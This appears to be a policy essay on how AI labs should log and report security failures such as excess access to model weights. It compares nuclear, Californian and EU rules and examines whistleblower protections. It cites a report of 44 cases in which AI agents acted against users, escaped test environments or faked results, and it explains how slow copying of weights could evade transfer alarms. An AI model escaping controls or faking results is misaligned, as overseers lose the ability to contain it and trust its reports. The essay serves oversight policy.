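| Occurred | From 5 May, 10:05 a.m., to 14 May, 11:00 a.m. |
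| System affected | Storage for the weights of an unreleased model |
| Description | An account that collects test results could also read the weights, which it did not need to do. |
| Possible users | Eleven engineers and two automated programs, one of which runs AI agents |
| Evidence of use | None. Storage records cover the whole period and show no reading or copying by the account. Nobody who can use the account can edit those records. |
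| Root causes | (1) An engineer gave the account access to a whole folder instead of one part of it. (2) The software that reviews such changes does not flag new access to weights. |
| Human error | Yes: the engineer's mistake and an inadequate review procedure |
| Earlier events | On 20 February the same software missed an account with access to training code. Staff corrected that account but not the software. |
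| Recurring failure | Yes, the second in three months |
| Immediate response | A security engineer revoked the access at 11:00 a.m. and replaced the account's credentials. |
| Corrective actions | Make the software flag new access to weights; check all other accounts. Both due 28 May. |
| Method of detection | Monthly review of permissions |
| Classification | Log only, because the records account for all nine days |
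| Written by | Security duty officer, 14 May, 3:40 p.m. |
| Status | Open until someone outside the storage team has tested the new check |

The rows for possible users and evidence of use have no equivalent in the nuclear list, but they matter most here. Without them, an outside reader could not tell whether "no sign of use" meant that staff had checked thoroughly or had nothing to check.

The next table compares what the lab would have to do in this case and in two worse ones. The nuclear-style rows apply the NRC's rules by analogy, since those rules do not cover AI labs. Those rows also assume that the lab's security plan sets a time limit for dealing with excess access.

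| Rule | Records complete, no sign of use | Two days of records missing | Records show that someone copied the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, and New York and Illinois from 2027 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, unless death or injury results |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably nothing | Unclear | Report within 5 days |
| Nuclear-style rule, plan allows 60 minutes | Log within 24 hours | Log within 24 hours | Telephone within 1 hour |
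| Nuclear-style rule, plan allows 30 minutes | Telephone within 8 hours | Telephone within 8 hours | Telephone within 1 hour |
| Ortega's regime, if extended to weight security | Report within 24 hours if the lab had claimed that only approved accounts could read the weights | Same | Report within 24 hours |
| Delaney and colleagues | Include in the three-monthly report | Same, or within 14 days if it undermines the safety argument | New safety argument within 14 days |

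If the lab had promised in its framework to give accounts only the access they need, it might have violated the framework, but California would still not require it to report or log the failure.

The event would also make a figure in the three-monthly report wrong. Delaney and colleagues ask for the approximate number of people who can reach the weights. If the lab had counted 40 people without including the eleven engineers, the real number during those nine days was 51.

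#### Why 40 minutes is the wrong measure

Under the nuclear-style rule, the outcome depends on whether 40 minutes was fast enough. That test doesn't suit model weights, because a thief can copy them without removing anything. Revoking access quickly protects against later copying, but not against copying during the previous nine days.

Nine days is also long enough to copy a model slowly. If the weights fill two terabytes, a thief copying steadily over that time would need only about 21 megabits per second, which an ordinary home broadband connection can carry. An alarm that looks for sudden large transfers could easily miss a transfer this slow.

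Under a better rule, the lab would log the failure if its records cover the whole period, could not be edited by the account's users, and show no copying. If records are missing, the lab would treat the weights as possibly lost and send a brief notice within 24 hours. This is an inference from the pathogen rule on missing vials.

The disadvantage is that a lab would have to report many thefts that never happened, because a disk had failed or someone had deleted old records. It could withdraw those reports later, as nuclear sites do. The rule would also give labs a reason to keep better access records, which they need anyway.

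### Where else the nuclear comparison fails

#### Thousands of events

A nuclear plant might log a failure or two a week, but a lab with thousands of accounts and automated programs could log thousands a year. Serious failures are rarer. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. Staff can investigate serious cases individually, and software can group minor failures by cause while keeping the date of each.

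This also helps to answer the objection that a log takes too much staff time. Suppose a lab has 3,000 failures a year and software drafts every entry. If staff spend ten minutes on each of 2,900 minor failures and four hours on each of the other 100, the total is about 880 hours, or half of one employee's working year. Investigating causes and making repairs would take much longer, but a well-run lab would have to do that anyway. The interruptions may annoy engineers out of proportion to the time they take, so engineers should only have to enter what the software cannot fill in.

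#### Systems that change every week

A nuclear plant can track the same door for decades, but a lab may replace a computing cluster or an internal model within weeks. To find trends, the lab should count failures by cause, because the machine involved may be gone before a pattern appears. Delaney and colleagues warn that many small changes to internal models can add up to a much riskier system, which is one reason they want regular reports even when no single change seems important.

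The security plan will change as well. Nuclear sites measure failures against a plan that the NRC has approved, but no US regulator approves a lab's plan. After an embarrassing failure, a lab could relax its plan so that similar events no longer count. Each entry should therefore name the version of the plan in force at the time, and the lab should deposit a fingerprint of every version alongside the log's fingerprints. This extends nuclear practice, where it is less needed.

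#### No inspector on site

Ortega notes that after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the NRC stationed at least two of its staff at every nuclear plant. He would give an AI agency comparable powers to examine models and documents after an incident and to order every relevant developer to fix the same weakness.

An embedded evaluator works on site, as an NRC inspector does, but has much less power. The inspector has a legal right to be there and works for an agency that can fine the company or suspend its licence. Frontier labs have no licence to suspend, and an evaluator is there because the lab agreed to it. The evaluator may also need to stay on good terms with the lab to have the contract renewed. Until inspectors have a legal right to enter frontier labs, the labs' own employees will often be the only people able to notice that an entry is missing from the log.

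### Protecting staff who see an event left out

The NRC's employee protection rule, 10 CFR 50.7, bars nuclear licensees and their contractors from punishing workers who report possible violations of nuclear law. Leaving a recordable event out of the log is such a violation, so the rule protects a guard who reports it to the NRC or an employer. The rule didn't prevent retaliation against the contract worker at St. Lucie, but it allowed the NRC to propose a fine.

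California's protections are harder to apply to a missing entry. Kodama and Chen describe two sets.

| | Nuclear rule | SB 53's whistleblower section | California's general whistleblower law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees of licensees and their contractors | Employees in California responsible for assessing or managing risk | All employees in California |
| What they can report | Possible violations of nuclear law | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's rules for developers | Violations of any state or federal law |
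| Whom they can tell | The NRC or their employer, among others | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate | A government or police body, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate |
| Does it cover a missing log entry? | Yes, if the rules required the entry | Only if the omission broke SB 53 or the event showed such a danger | Only if the omission broke a law |

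In the case of the nine days, an engineer who complained that the lab had not logged the failure might have no protection under either Californian law, because no law required the entry. To be protected, employees need only reasonable cause to believe that they are reporting a violation or a danger, which helps in doubtful cases. SB 53 also requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates for the person who used it. That channel is also for reports of violations and dangers, so a lab that wanted it to take complaints about the log would have to extend it.

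Employees whose contracts come under EU law were due to gain enforceable protection in August 2026 for reporting violations of the AI Act. They can write directly to the European AI Office through its online tool.

None of the recipients in the Californian laws is an embedded evaluator, and this gap may already matter. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni also said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and frightened employees are unlikely to tell an evaluator about an entry missing from the log.

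A lab could fix part of this without a new law. It could name its evaluators as permitted recipients of complaints about the log, and extend the promise to contractors. It could also give everyone who reports a failure a receipt number, and let the outside reader check that each number leads to an entry or a written reason for rejecting the report. An employee could then send the reader only the number, without revealing anything confidential.

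A lab would go further if it promised in its published framework to keep a complete log, because SB 53 makes such promises binding on large developers. An engineer who reported a missing entry would then be reporting a violation of the law, and both Californian protections could apply.
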